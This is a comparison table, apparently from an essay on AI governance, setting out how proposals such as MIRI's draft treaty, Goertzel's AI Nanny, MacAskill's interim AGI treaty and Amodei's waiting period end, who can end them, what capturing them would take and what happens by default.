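| MIRI's draft treaty | A unanimous Executive Council, or the departure of a great power | At first, the United States and China together; either could wreck it alone | Both governments to lift the ban lawfully, or one great power willing to defy it | The restrictions continue |
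| Goertzel's AI Nanny | A handover to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | The Nanny, once it has a successor | Influence over the Nanny's goals or the successor's design | A stronger AI takes over, with no end date |
| MacAskill's interim AGI treaty | Definitive arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 | Two-thirds of the votes, which must include the United States | For the United States, a few more votes or a copy of the model's weights; for anyone else, American help or a successful theft | The draft does not specify |
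| Amodei's waiting period | The passing of 60 to 90 days | Nobody needs to act, but an agency can extend the wait | Influence over the agency, or a company willing to break the law | Development resumes |
| AI institution that protects an amendment procedure (*AGI and Lock-in*) | An amendment that its AI systems accept as valid | Whoever the founders authorized, such as voters | Control of the amendment channel, or of the tested version to which the AI systems return | The latest rules continue |
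| Critch's AI immune system | Members switching off their own devices | Each member, if it controls its devices | Control over the definition of rogue AI, if members share one | Protection lasts while members maintain it |
| Mutual threat of sabotage | States giving up the threat, or a project that escapes it | Each state can give up its own threat, at its own risk | A project hidden for long enough to finish | The standoff continues |
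| Narrow ban with separate rules for its parts | Three public votes over ten years, then release in steps | Key holders outside the enforcement body | Control of the key holders through all three votes, or of enough inspectors to make the ban useless | The ban continues and all other powers lapse |
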